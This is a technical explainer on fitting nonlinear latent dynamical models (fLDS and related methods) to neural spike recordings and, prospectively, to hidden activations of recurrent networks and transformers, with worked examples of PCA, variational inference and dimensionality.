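# Fitting nonlinear latent dynamical models to the hidden activations of recurrent networks and transformers

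## Activations, dimensionality reduction and latent dynamics

A latent dynamical model is a statistical model that attributes many measurements taken over time to a few latent variables, which are not measured directly and change from one moment to the next by a fixed rule. Neuroscientists developed many of these models for recordings of dozens or hundreds of brain cells in animals reaching for a target or watching a moving pattern. The activations of an artificial neural network can be arranged in the same kind of table, with one column per unit and one row per step, and researchers have looked for simple structure in them since at least the early 1990s. The usual tools are linear, so they find flat structure. *Linear dynamical neural population models through nonlinear embeddings* (Gao, Archer and colleagues, 2016) introduced fLDS, a family of nonlinear models for brain recordings. These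 models keep the rule of change linear but let each cell's activity depend nonlinearly on the latent variables. The question here is whether such a model would find low-dimensional structure in an artificial network that the linear tools miss.

### Hidden activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output from its input through intermediate vectors. A hidden activation is one of these vectors, the list of numbers computed at one layer and one step. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time, and a single vector carries forward whatever it retains of earlier items. At each step, a simple recurrent network multiplies the previous vector by a fixed weight matrix, adds a contribution from the new item and applies a squashing function to every entry. If the network has 100 units and processes 50 words, its activations form a path of 50 points in a 100-dimensional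 space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists among the field's early efforts a 1991 study in which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman followed such paths as a recurrent network processed a sentence word by word.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token its own vector and revises that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which treats each token separately. In the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), each layer adds the attention block's output to the current vector, then adds the feed-forward block's output to that sum. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that a layer adds to its input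 rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is a running total of everything earlier layers have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues also noted that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the transformer's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of the vector to have a meaning of its own, and an analysis has to treat the vector as a whole. Choosing a time axis is also harder for a transformer than for a recurrent network, which has one obvious choice, because a transformer's vectors form a sequence both along the text and up through the layers.

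### Flat dimensions and curved ones

The standard way to simplify such data is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts from a matrix whose rows are the hidden activations, with the average row subtracted from each. PCA finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction perpendicular to the first along which they vary most, and so on. If σ_k is the k-th singular value of the centred matrix, the share of the total variance along direction k is σ_k² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. When a few directions account for nearly all the variance, a researcher can discard the rest and lose little.

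Points spread evenly around a circle in a plane have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the angle, determines each point's position. Their linear dimension is two, because they vary equally along both axes of the plane. PCA assigns 50% of the variance to each direction, and dropping either would flatten the circle into a line segment on which opposite sides coincide. Adding a third coordinate that rises and falls twice per lap, with the same amplitude as the first two, bends the circle out of its plane. PCA then finds three directions with a third of the variance each, but the angle still determines every point's position.

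Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, draw this distinction for brain recordings, using "embedding dimension" for the linear count. In practice they measure it as the number of flat dimensions needed to capture a chosen fraction of the variance, commonly 80%. The review *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines it more strictly, as the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole surface. This definition suits ideal shapes, but a little independent noise in every unit would raise the dimension to the full number of units. Real data therefore require a threshold, and the result depends on which one is chosen.

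Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a bent ring in real neurons, found in cells in the mouse thalamus that track which way the animal's head points. The population's activity lay around a ring with an intrinsic dimension of one, and position on the ring matched head direction, but the ring was twisted like an elastic band, so its linear dimension was much larger than one. The linear dimension is thus an upper limit on the intrinsic one. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) points out that a low linear dimension is evidence that the activity is simple, but a high one is not evidence that it is complicated. A nonlinear method might be useful when the linear dimension is high.

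### The latent state, its dynamics and the readout

PCA takes no account of time. Shuffle the rows of the matrix and the same directions come out. A latent dynamical model uses the order. At each step there is a short vector z(t), the latent state, which nobody observes, and a longer vector x(t) of observed activity, which depends on it. In the form that Gao and colleagues use, two equations define the model:

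z(t+1) = A z(t) + Gaussian noise

expected value of x(t) = f(z(t))

The top line is a linear dynamical system (LDS), in which the next state is a fixed matrix A times the current state, plus random noise. The function f in the bottom line is the readout, which converts the latent state into the expected activity of each unit. The observed activity varies around that expectation according to some noise model.

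A minimal example has one latent variable and no noise, with z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t). Starting from 1, the state loses a tenth of its value at each step, giving 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and decays toward zero. Suppose two units read out this state linearly as z and 2z. The observed points are (1, 2), (0.9, 1.8), (0.81, 1.62) and (0.729, 1.458). They lie on a straight line, so PCA needs only one direction to describe them.

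Changing the readout to z and z² moves the points to (1, 1), (0.9, 0.81), (0.81, 0.656) and (0.729, 0.531), which lie on a parabola. The curvature comes entirely from the readout, since the dynamics are unchanged. The curve is nearly straight over this short range, so PCA still puts more than 99.9% of the variance on one direction. If the state instead ranged evenly from −1 to 1, the leading direction would hold about 79% of the variance, just short of the usual threshold. PCA would need two dimensions to reach it, even though one variable generates the data. Whether curvature shows up in PCA therefore depends on the range of the state as well as the shape of the readout.

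A linear model with two latent variables can also reproduce the parabola perfectly. It multiplies one variable by 0.9 and the other by 0.81 at every step, and each unit's activation equals one of the variables. So a linear method can still fit curved data, but it may need more dimensions. A fair test has to compare models at the same number of latent dimensions, or compare how many dimensions each needs to predict equally well.

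### Why neuroscientists wanted such models

Brain cells signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that experimenters count in short windows of time. The counts are small and erratic, and they vary between repeats of the same trial. In *Empirical models of spiking in neural populations*, Macke, Büsing and colleagues (2011) worked with 92 units from the motor cortex of one monkey over 108 trials, and only 8.13% of the 10-millisecond windows contained any spikes. An electrode array samples a tiny part of the tissue, so when the activity of two recorded cells rises and falls together, a direct connection between them is an unlikely explanation. Shared input from the surrounding population is more plausible, and a latent state is a natural way to represent it.

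A latent variable model also needs fewer weights than a model that couples units directly. Five latent variables can link 92 units through 92 × 5 = 460 readout weights, while coupling every unit directly to every other takes 92 × 91 = 8,372 weights, even with only one per connection. Macke and colleagues used a five-dimensional latent model called PLDS, in which the logarithm of each firing rate is linear in the latent state. They found that it predicted held-out activity better than the directly coupled models they tried.

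The shortage of trials has worsened as recordings have grown. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, cite an experiment with about 1,000 neurons and 600 trials. That many neurons have 499,500 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate individually from 600 trials. But if the variability has only about d effective dimensions, the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to d times the logarithm of the number of neurons. It also helps if the latent state changes slowly. A single short time bin reveals very little about the state, but a model with smooth dynamics can pool neighbouring bins, which reflect nearly the same state. *Quantifying Signal-to-Noise Ratio in Neural Latent Trajectories via Fisher Information* (2024) applies this reasoning to 54 neurons from a monkey's frontal cortex, replacing the 54 noisy traces with three latent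 variables.

### Why interpretability researchers might want them

These shortages mostly disappear in an artificial network, because a researcher can record its activations exactly and in full. A latent model is attractive there because it could describe more briefly what the network computes step by step. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) argue for this approach in *Transformer Dynamics* by analogy with neuroscience, where tracking the activity of a whole population of neurons over time has explained things that studying single cells did not. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, at two points in each of its 32 layers. This gives 64 snapshots of 4,096 numbers each, or 262,144 numbers per token. If two latent variables could describe the snapshots accurately, each token would need only 128 numbers, plus one rule for how the variables change and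 one readout, both shared across all inputs.

This kind of compression is useful only if it preserves the information the network uses. Variance is a poor guide to that, because a direction along which activations barely vary can still affect the output. Ideally, the result would resemble the head-direction ring, where a single recovered variable turned out to be the quantity the cells track.

### Three places for the nonlinearity

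"Linear" and "nonlinear" can each describe the readout, the dynamics or the encoder, which estimates the latent state from the observed activity.

A linear readout confines the expected activity to a flat space with no more dimensions than the latent state, whereas a nonlinear readout can bend that space into a ring or a saddle. Linear dynamics can make the latent state decay, grow or rotate. Without outside input, only nonlinear dynamics can make it settle into one of two separate resting points depending on where it started, as a network that stores a yes-or-no decision might.

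The encoder maps activity back to the latent state. When the dynamics and readout are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the best estimate of the latent state is a linear function of the data, and the Kalman filter computes it exactly. With a nonlinear readout or spike counts, the exact calculation is intractable, and researchers commonly train a neural network to approximate it. A nonlinear encoder does not make the underlying model nonlinear. For example, Gao and colleagues fitted the older PLDS with a neural-network encoder, and the model's log firing rates remained linear in the latent state.

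Other models make different parts flexible. *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) introduced LFADS, which uses a recurrent network for the dynamics and a simple readout. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) introduced ODIN, which has both flexible dynamics and a flexible readout.

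| Model | Dynamics | Readout | Estimate of the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian LDS | linear | linear | linear (Kalman filter) |
| PLDS | linear | linear in the log firing rate | optimisation on each trial, or a neural network |
| fLDS | linear | neural network | neural network |
| LFADS | recurrent network | linear in the log firing rate | recurrent network |
| ODIN | neural network | neural network, nearly one-to-one | recurrent network |

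Which parts of a latent dynamical model need to be nonlinear has to be tested empirically. Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi (2024), in *Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics*, built a model in which each part can be made linear or nonlinear separately, and fitted it to recordings from four monkeys performing four movement tasks. Making only the mapping from latent state to behaviour nonlinear was largely sufficient to predict both the neural activity and the movements. This result concerns movement and the cortex, so it is not a reason to expect the same of a language model. It does show that a nonlinear model can outperform a linear one even when most of its parts could have been linear.

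### Two ways the answer could be no

A network's activations may have no curved structure for a nonlinear readout to capture. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a popular working assumption in interpretability, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and activations are roughly weighted sums of such directions. If this were a complete description and the weights varied independently, the activations would fill a flat region, and a nonlinear readout would have no advantage over a linear one. Gao and colleagues saw the equivalent in simulation. On spikes they generated from a linear readout, their flexible model predicted no better than the linear one. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with substantial counterexamples, including algorithms that networks carry out through nonlinear transformations of their inputs.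 Whether activations have curved structure is therefore an open question, and the answer may differ between networks.

Or the curved structure may exist, but the method may fail to recover it reliably. Versteeg and colleagues point out that many combinations of dynamics and readout describe the same system equally well. In the parabola example, the latent state could be the cube of z instead of z. It would then be multiplied by 0.729 at each step instead of 0.9, and the two units would equal its cube root and the square of its cube root. This model produces the same four points, but its latent state decays at a different rate. Gaussian noise of constant variance in the latent state would make the two models distinguishable in principle, but only with enough data.

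A worse failure can occur when the readout is not injective, meaning that different latent states can produce the same activity. Training can then favor latent motion that has no counterpart in the system under study, because the extra motion improves the fit and incurs no penalty. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that accurate reconstruction of the recorded activity is not a reliable sign that the latent dynamics are right.

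## How a nonlinear latent model is fitted to spike counts

An fLDS model has less of the freedom that Versteeg and colleagues warn about, because its latent dynamics are linear. Its flexible readout still makes it hard to fit, so Gao and colleagues trained the model and its neural-network encoder together. They tested the method on simulated spikes and recordings from two areas of monkey cortex.

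### The generative model

Neuroscientists usually repeat an experiment many times and divide each repeat, or trial, into short time bins. An fLDS model describes how the spike counts of one trial are generated. The first latent state, z(1), is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and covariance. The state then follows linear dynamics, in which each step multiplies it by an m × m matrix A, where m is the number of latent variables, and adds Gaussian noise with covariance Q. Statisticians call this part of the model the prior because it makes some latent paths more probable than others before we see the counts. If A rotates the state a little at each step and Q is small, smooth circling paths are more probable than jagged ones.

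The readout f then maps the latent state z(t) to a firing rate for each neuron. Gao and colleagues used a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 60 units each and tanh activations, which follow an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The Poisson version, PfLDS, exponentiates each output to keep the rates positive. Neuron i's count in bin t is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i(t), the i-th entry of f(z(t)). The neurons share the hidden layers, but each has its own output weights, so each can respond differently to the latent state.

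PLDS, the older model from Macke and colleagues, has the same prior and the same Poisson noise. In its basic form, the readout is

λ_i(t) = exp(c_i · z(t) + d_i)

where c_i is a list of m weights and d_i sets the neuron's baseline rate. Along any straight line through the latent space, a neuron's rate can only rise, fall or stay flat. A neuron that fires most when a latent variable is near zero and less on either side therefore needs a second variable in PLDS, as the parabola did with a linear readout. The price of the flexibility is a larger readout. For 63 neurons and two latent variables, PLDS has 189 readout parameters and the network in PfLDS has 7,683.

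The noise model is a separate choice. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and real neurons can be more regular or more erratic than that. For this reason Gao and colleagues also used a generalised count distribution, in which the probability of k spikes is proportional to

exp(λk + g(k)) / k!

and the fitting procedure learns the function g for each neuron. If g is zero everywhere, this is the Poisson distribution with mean exp(λ). If g bends downward, large counts become rarer and the spread narrows. At the extreme, g can rule out every count above one, so that a bin holds either one spike or none. The model with this noise is GCLDS if the readout is linear and GCfLDS if it is a neural network.

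### The evidence lower bound

The natural way to fit such a model would be to choose the parameters that maximize p(x), the probability of the recorded counts. This probability is the integral of p(x, z) over every possible latent path z. With two latent variables and 90 bins, the integral is over 180 dimensions, and with a neural-network readout it has no closed form. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution over latent paths given the counts, has no closed form for the same reason.

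The posterior is easier to approximate in PLDS because its logarithm is concave in z, so it has a single peak. Macke and colleagues found that peak and fitted a Gaussian there, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. A neural-network readout doesn't guarantee a single peak. If a neuron fires strongly in two separate regions of the latent space, a burst of spikes can produce a peak in each.

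Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a distribution q(z|x) from a tractable family and adjusts q until it is as close as the family allows. The quantity to maximise comes from a short derivation. For any path z, p(x) equals p(x, z) divided by p(z|x). Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z|x), gives

log p(x) = log [p(x, z) / q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x) / p(z|x)]

The left side does not depend on z, so it stays the same when we average both sides over paths drawn from q:

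log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, reaching zero only when the two match. The first term on the right therefore cannot exceed log p(x), so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Changing q does not affect log p(x), so a change in q that increases the ELBO must reduce the divergence. Increasing the ELBO by changing the model's parameters raises the lower bound on log p(x). Gao and colleagues optimized q and the model's parameters together.

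The ELBO has a second form, which shows what the training rewards:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is high when the sampled latent paths produce rates λ that fit the counts x. For Poisson noise, it is the sum of x log λ − λ − log x! over all neurons and bins, averaged over the sampled paths. The second part penalizes latent paths that are improbable under the linear dynamics.

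The bound can be tight, as a small example with one neuron, one bin and one latent variable shows. The latent variable z has a standard Gaussian prior, the rate is exp(z), and the neuron fires three times. Among Gaussian choices of q, the ELBO is highest when q has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.55. This mean lies between 0, the prior mean, and 1.10, the value of z at which the expected count is three. The ELBO there is −2.528, about 0.01 below the exact log probability of three spikes, which is −2.517 by numerical integration.

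This case is easy because the average of exp(z) has a formula when z is Gaussian. If a neural network replaces z, that formula no longer applies, and the average has to be estimated from random samples.

### Reparameterised samples

Sampling creates a difficulty of its own. Gradient ascent needs to know how the ELBO changes when the parameters of q change, and a random draw from q hides that dependence. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) moves the randomness outside. The program first draws ε from a standard Gaussian, which has no parameters, and then computes

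z = μ + Lε

where μ is the mean of q and L is a square root of its covariance, meaning that L times its transpose gives the covariance. Once ε is fixed, z is an ordinary function of μ and L. In the three-spike case z = 0.69 + 0.55ε, so a draw of ε = 1 gives z = 1.24, and raising the mean by 0.01 raises z by exactly 0.01. The chain rule can then carry the gradient from the fit of the counts, back through the readout, to the encoder that produced μ and L. Archer, Buesing and colleagues (2015), in *Black box variational inference for state space models*, the method on which fLDS relies, point out that this gradient estimate has much lower variance than earlier sampling estimates.

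In each training step of fLDS, the program picks a trial at random and passes its counts through the encoder to get μ and L. It draws a single ε, computes one latent path, and runs the path through the readout to get firing rates. It then adds the log-probability of the counts given those rates, the log-probability of the path under the linear dynamics, and the entropy of q, which has an exact formula for a Gaussian. Finally, it adjusts all the parameters slightly to increase this sum. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this kind of training doubly stochastic, because the choice of data and the draw of ε both add noise to the gradient. Neither biases the gradient, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

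The procedure works with any form of readout or noise, as long as the program can evaluate the log probability and differentiate it, which is why Archer and colleagues call it a black-box method. Swapping Poisson noise for generalised count noise changes one line of the score and needs no new derivation.

### Linking neighbouring time bins

The distribution q has to cover a whole latent path, so its covariance could require too much computation. With two latent variables and 90 bins, a full covariance matrix is 180 × 180 and has 16,290 distinct entries. Treating the bins as independent would reduce the computation, but it would lose the smoothness over time that is a reason to use a dynamical model.

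The linear dynamics suggest a better option. Each step contributes this term to the log of the prior:

−½ (z(t+1) − A z(t))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (z(t+1) − A z(t))

Multiplying it out gives products of z(t) with itself, of z(t+1) with itself and of z(t) with z(t+1). No term multiplies z(t) by z(t+2) or any later state. In a Gaussian distribution, the coefficients of these products are the entries of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance. If we divide the precision matrix into m × m blocks, one for each pair of time bins, only the blocks on the diagonal and directly beside it are nonzero, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal. A typical diagonal block is Q⁻¹ + AᵀQ⁻¹A, and the block linking bin t+1 to bin t is −Q⁻¹A.

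Observing the counts preserves this pattern because the counts in bin t depend only on z(t). With Gaussian noise and a linear readout, each observation adds only to its own diagonal block of the precision matrix, so the exact posterior's precision matrix is also block-tridiagonal. With spikes and a neural-network readout, the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, but it still directly links only adjacent bins. Gao and colleagues therefore chose a Gaussian q with a block-tridiagonal precision matrix.

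The encoder processes each bin separately, passing its counts through two hidden layers of 60 tanh units. It outputs an estimate of the latent state and a precision that indicates how reliable the estimate is. A second set of learned matrices, analogous to A and Q but separate from them, links neighbouring estimates. When the encoder assigns a bin low precision, the final estimate depends mostly on the surrounding bins.

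Two bins can be correlated even when the entries linking them in the precision matrix are zero, because the correlation can pass through the bins in between. For example, if one latent variable keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, its states ten bins apart still have a correlation of about 0.35 in the long run. A sparse precision matrix can therefore represent a covariance matrix with no zero entries. For two latent variables and 90 bins, the precision matrix has 626 distinct numbers, while the full covariance matrix has 16,290.

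The savings in time are larger. To draw a path, the program factors the precision matrix as RRᵀ, where R is lower triangular, and computes z = μ + R⁻ᵀε. Because of the block pattern, R has blocks only on the diagonal and just below it, so the program can work through the trial bin by bin, using only the result from the adjacent bin. The computation time therefore grows in proportion to the trial's length, rather than to the cube of its length as it would with a dense matrix.

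Archer and colleagues checked the approximation in a case with a known answer. They simulated 5,000 time points from a linear system with two latent variables and 100 observed ones, then trained five-layer networks to produce the posterior. The posterior means agreed closely with the exact Kalman solution. A full posterior covariance matrix for that series would have had about 50 million distinct entries.

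### Simulated spikes

The flexible model had no advantage in the first simulations. Gao and colleagues generated spikes for 100 neurons from two latent variables, with 200 bins per trial. Each neuron's readout was a linear combination of the latent variables passed through one fixed function shared by all neurons. They trained on 20 trials, tested on 20 others and repeated this ten times. The three datasets had Bernoulli noise, which allows at most one spike per bin, Poisson noise, and negative binomial noise, which produces more variable counts than Poisson. The score is the average log probability that a model assigns to a held-out count when it predicts each bin from the ones before it, so values closer to zero are better.

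| Model | Fitting method | Bernoulli | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDS | Laplace | −0.446 | −0.385 | −0.359 |
| PLDS | variational | −0.445 | −0.387 | −0.363 |
| PfLDS | variational | −0.445 | −0.387 | −0.362 |
| GCLDS | variational | −0.390 | −0.386 | −0.361 |
| GCfLDS | variational | −0.390 | −0.386 | −0.361 |

Replacing a linear readout with a neural network changed the score by 0.001 at most, even though the network has far more parameters and was trained on only 20 trials. On the Bernoulli data, the choice of noise model mattered much more. Poisson noise allows more than one spike in a bin that can hold only one, and the generalised count models, which can learn that limit, improved the score by about 0.055. A researcher who changed the readout and the noise model together could easily attribute the improvement to the readout.

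The variational method was slower than the Laplace approximation here, taking about 50 minutes against three to five for PLDS, and it scored slightly worse. However, it also works for readouts without a single-peaked posterior, and it can start learning before it has gone through all the data.

In the next simulation, Gao and colleagues used a readout that no linear model can match. Grid cells fire when an animal is at any of many regularly spaced places, so as the animal walks in a straight line their activity rises and falls repeatedly. The simulation had 100 neurons and one latent variable, which kept 0.99 of its value at each step and picked up noise with a variance of 0.01. Each neuron's log firing rate was

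2 sin(ωz + φ) − 2

with a random phase φ for each neuron. The frequency ω was 1 for half the neurons and 3 for the other half. The rates ran from 0.018 to 1 spike per bin. Over most of a trial the latent variable stays between about −1.4 and 1.4. A neuron with frequency 1 goes through less than half a cycle over that range, so an exponential can sometimes imitate it. A neuron with frequency 3 goes through about one and a third cycles, and a PLDS readout with one latent variable cannot follow it up and down.

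After training on 150 trials of 120 bins each, PfLDS scored −0.581 on held-out trials and PLDS scored −0.622, each with a standard error of 0.006. PfLDS therefore assigned about 4% more probability to a typical held-out count, a small difference that accumulates over the 12,000 counts in a trial. PfLDS also recovered the true path of the latent variable, apart from its scale, while PLDS recovered neither the path nor the firing rates.

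Both models had one latent dimension in this test, the correct number, so the scores do not show how many dimensions PLDS would have needed to predict as well as fLDS. The data also fully matched fLDS's assumptions about the dynamics, which were linear and Gaussian. The simulation shows that the fitting method can find a hidden variable when its assumptions hold, a necessary check before applying any method to real data.

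### Visual and motor cortex

The first recording came from the primary visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. A screen showed the monkey a drifting grating of light and dark bars in one of 72 orientations, each repeated 50 times. Gao and colleagues used 63 neurons that had clear orientation preferences and cut 900 milliseconds of each trial into 90 bins. For each of 12 orientations, they pooled the trials with those from the two nearest orientations, which gave 120 trials for training and 30 for testing. The models received only the spikes.

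PLDS needed about ten latent dimensions to predict the held-out spikes as well as PfLDS did with three. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the simple oscillating stimulus that drives most of the activity. The grating drifted at 6.25 cycles per second, so one cycle lasted 16 bins. Two latent variables can track the cycle by rotating 22.5 degrees per bin. With only this pair, each neuron's log rate in PLDS is a sine wave with one peak per cycle. A neuron that fires twice per cycle needs a second pair of latent variables rotating twice as fast, and sharper firing patterns need further pairs. PfLDS can produce all of these patterns from the first pair because its readout is nonlinear. Ten dimensions would be enough for five such pairs, although nobody checked that PLDS used them this way.

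The second analysis combined all 72 orientations, with ten training trials from each. PfLDS again predicted better with few dimensions. When Gao and colleagues plotted the average paths from a four-dimensional PfLDS, each orientation traced a circle, and the circles together formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Two angles specify a point on a torus, so the shape fits a stimulus with two circular properties, the phase of the moving bars and their orientation. It is encouraging that the model arranged the activity this way without access to either property. However, the evidence for the torus was a plot of the first three principal components, and many different sets of latent variables would also trace a torus.

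In the motor cortex data, a monkey reached from the centre of a screen to one of 14 targets while electrodes recorded 105 neurons. The training set had 50 reaches to each target and the test set had six, with 21 bins of 20 milliseconds per reach. PfLDS and GCfLDS with two or three latent dimensions predicted better than their linear counterparts with many more. Models with generalised count noise predicted better than those with Poisson noise, whether the readout was linear or nonlinear, because these neurons fire more regularly than a Poisson process. In two dimensions, PfLDS also separated the reaches by target and put them in the same order as the targets on the screen, again without using target labels in the fit.

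On both recordings, a nonlinear readout predicted unseen spikes better with fewer latent dimensions. We cannot check directly whether the recovered latent variables are correct, because nobody knows the true latent state of a monkey's cortex. In their work on LFADS, Pandarinath and colleagues say that a ground truth may not even exist for real recordings, since a firing rate at one instant of one trial is an abstraction that no experiment can measure. The match with the grating and the targets is the best available substitute, but it shows only that the latent state carries information about the task, which a distorted version of the same state would also carry.

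Using fewer latent dimensions does not make the model simpler overall. For the 63 visual neurons, the readout of a three-dimensional PfLDS has 7,743 parameters, about eleven times as many as the readout of a ten-dimensional PLDS. Testing on held-out trials guards against overfitting, but some of the complexity has moved from the latent state into the readout, where it is harder to see. Predicting one bin ahead is also an easy test of the dynamics. The model estimates its current state from every bin up to the present, so the matrix A only has to advance that estimate by 10 or 20 milliseconds.

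### Relatives with other dynamics or other inference

Later methods changed nearly every part of this design. Some, such as CEBRA, keep only an encoder, while others keep the generative model but change its dynamics or how they infer the latent state.

LFADS replaces the matrix A with a recurrent network. An encoder reads the whole trial forwards and backwards and produces a starting state, from which the recurrent network generates the rest of the path. Training again maximises an ELBO. The simplest version adds no noise after the starting state, but LFADS can also infer outside inputs that push the network off course. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016) compared LFADS with PfLDS on spikes from 30 simulated neurons driven by the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. PfLDS captured 78%, 73% and 37% of the variance of the three variables, and LFADS captured 83%,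 90% and 82%. The test favoured LFADS because the simulation paired nonlinear dynamics with a log-linear readout, the reverse of what fLDS assumes. On simulated spikes from a chaotic recurrent network of 50 units, LFADS also recovered the firing rate of every neuron better than PfLDS did, with 20 latent dimensions for each method. In monkey motor cortex, Pandarinath and colleagues used the rates LFADS inferred for 202 neurons to predict hand velocity, and explained 90% of its variance. The best of the simpler methods they compared reached 69%, but PfLDS was not among them.

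VIND extends fLDS directly. Hernandez, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Nonlinear Evolution via Spatially-Dependent Linear Dynamics for Electrophysiology*, let the matrix A vary with the latent state by adding α times the output of a neural network. With α = 0 the model is exactly fLDS. They used α = 0.01, which keeps the dynamics close to linear around any one state but lets them differ between states. The posterior no longer has a Gaussian form, so VIND approximates it with a Gaussian that it refines by repeated substitution, and computing time still grows linearly with trial length. As a harder test than one-step prediction, Hernandez's team estimated the latent state from the complete trial, ran the dynamics forward for up to 30 steps without further data and compared the output with the actual data. On Lorenz data, VIND's predictions hardly deteriorated over 30 steps and were best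 with three latent dimensions, the true number. On voltage recordings from single cells, VIND beat fLDS with Gaussian noise by an order of magnitude. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the dynamics more cleanly by comparing two models of spike counts that differ only in their dynamics. The model with neural-network dynamics made better forward predictions than the one with a matrix at all four latent dimensions tried, from 5 to 20. An fLDS model can therefore predict the next bin well and still have poor dynamics.

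*Dynamical flexible inference of nonlinear latent factors and structures* (Abbaspourazad, Erturk and colleagues, 2023) introduces DFINE, which keeps the linear dynamics but puts a second layer of latent variables between them and the neurons. A linear dynamical system drives this middle layer with some noise, and a neural network maps the middle layer to the recorded activity. An encoder estimates the middle layer separately at each time step. The rest of the model is linear and Gaussian, so an ordinary Kalman filter can infer the dynamical state from those estimates. This inference can run in real time and skip over missing data, neither of which fLDS handles directly. DFINE was trained to predict future activity, after training on the ELBO proved unstable. Across four monkey datasets of smoothed firing rates and field potentials, its neural predictions were 25% to 49% better than those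 of a linear model, and they also beat those of fLDS on all four. The extra layer and the training objective changed together, so the comparison does not show which one helped. DFINE assumes Gaussian observations, but *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (2025) uses a similar design with Poisson noise for spikes. DFINE also outperformed LFADS on all four datasets, and a Lorenz simulation suggests a reason. In the simulation, DFINE was more accurate when the dynamics were noisy, and LFADS was more accurate when they were almost deterministic. The dynamics inside an artificial network may be closer to the almost deterministic case.

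## Checking whether linear methods miss anything

A nonlinear readout justifies its extra parameters only if the activations lie on a curved manifold. Researchers can check this before fitting a latent dynamical model by comparing the number of linear dimensions the activations span with the number of variables that determine them. A gap between the two is evidence of curvature, but both numbers are easy to misinterpret. Other linear methods can also find some of the structure that PCA misses.

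### A curve that fills four flat dimensions

In a hypothetical network, 100 units all respond to one phase, θ, which turns by the same angle at every step. Fifty have the activation cos(θ + φ), where φ is a fixed offset for each unit and the offsets cover the circle evenly. The other fifty have the activation cos(3θ + φ), so they peak three times per turn. The phase alone determines all 100 activations, so the intrinsic dimension is one.

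PCA gives a different count. The response of a unit in the first group expands to

cos(θ + φ) = cos φ cos θ − sin φ sin θ

Every unit in this group is a fixed weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, so the activity of all fifty units lies in a plane. The second group's activity lies in another plane, with coordinates cos 3θ and sin 3θ. Over a full turn, the four coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. PCA therefore finds four components with 25% of the variance each, and keeping three would retain 75%, short of the usual 80% threshold.

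A model with a nonlinear readout needs only two latent variables, z = (cos θ, sin θ). A fixed rotation matrix advances them from one step to the next, so the dynamics are linear. The first group reads them out linearly. For the second group, the triple-angle identity

cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ

shows what the readout has to do. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the two latent variables, u = cos(θ + φ/3), and outputs 4u³ − 3u. A small neural network can learn such a smooth function.

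A linear dynamical system with four latent variables fits the same data perfectly, by rotating one pair at the basic rate and the other pair three times as fast. The four PCA components therefore keep all the information, but they don't show that the first angle always determines the second. PCA would still return four components of 25% if the second group followed an unrelated phase, so the percentages alone can't distinguish the two cases. In the unrelated case, two numbers would determine the activations, and a model with linear dynamics would need four latent variables whatever its readout.

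### Before and after the activation function

A unit in an artificial network usually computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function to produce the post-activation. Because of this function, low-dimensional pre-activations can produce high-dimensional post-activations. In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent network in which they could calculate the dimensions of both exactly.

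Their units sit at random angles on a ring, and the weight between two units is a shifted cosine of the angle between them. The weight matrix therefore has rank two, so the signals between units always lie in one plane, however many units there are. The pre-activations settle into that plane, so the pre-activation dimension (the linear dimension before the nonlinearity) is two. Within the plane, the distance r from the centre changes at the rate 1 − r, so the state approaches a circle of radius one and then travels around it at a steady speed.

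Each unit outputs one when its pre-activation is zero or more, and zero otherwise, so it is on for half of every turn. This square wave is a sum of sine waves at 1, 3, 5 and every higher odd multiple of the basic frequency. Each multiple m adds two flat dimensions, as the tripled frequency did earlier. In a large network, each of these two dimensions accounts for 4/(π²m²) of the variance, which is 40.5% for m = 1, 4.5% for m = 3 and 1.6% for m = 5. The post-activation dimension is therefore two at an 80% threshold, nine at 95% and 41 at 99%, even though a single angle determines every unit's output.

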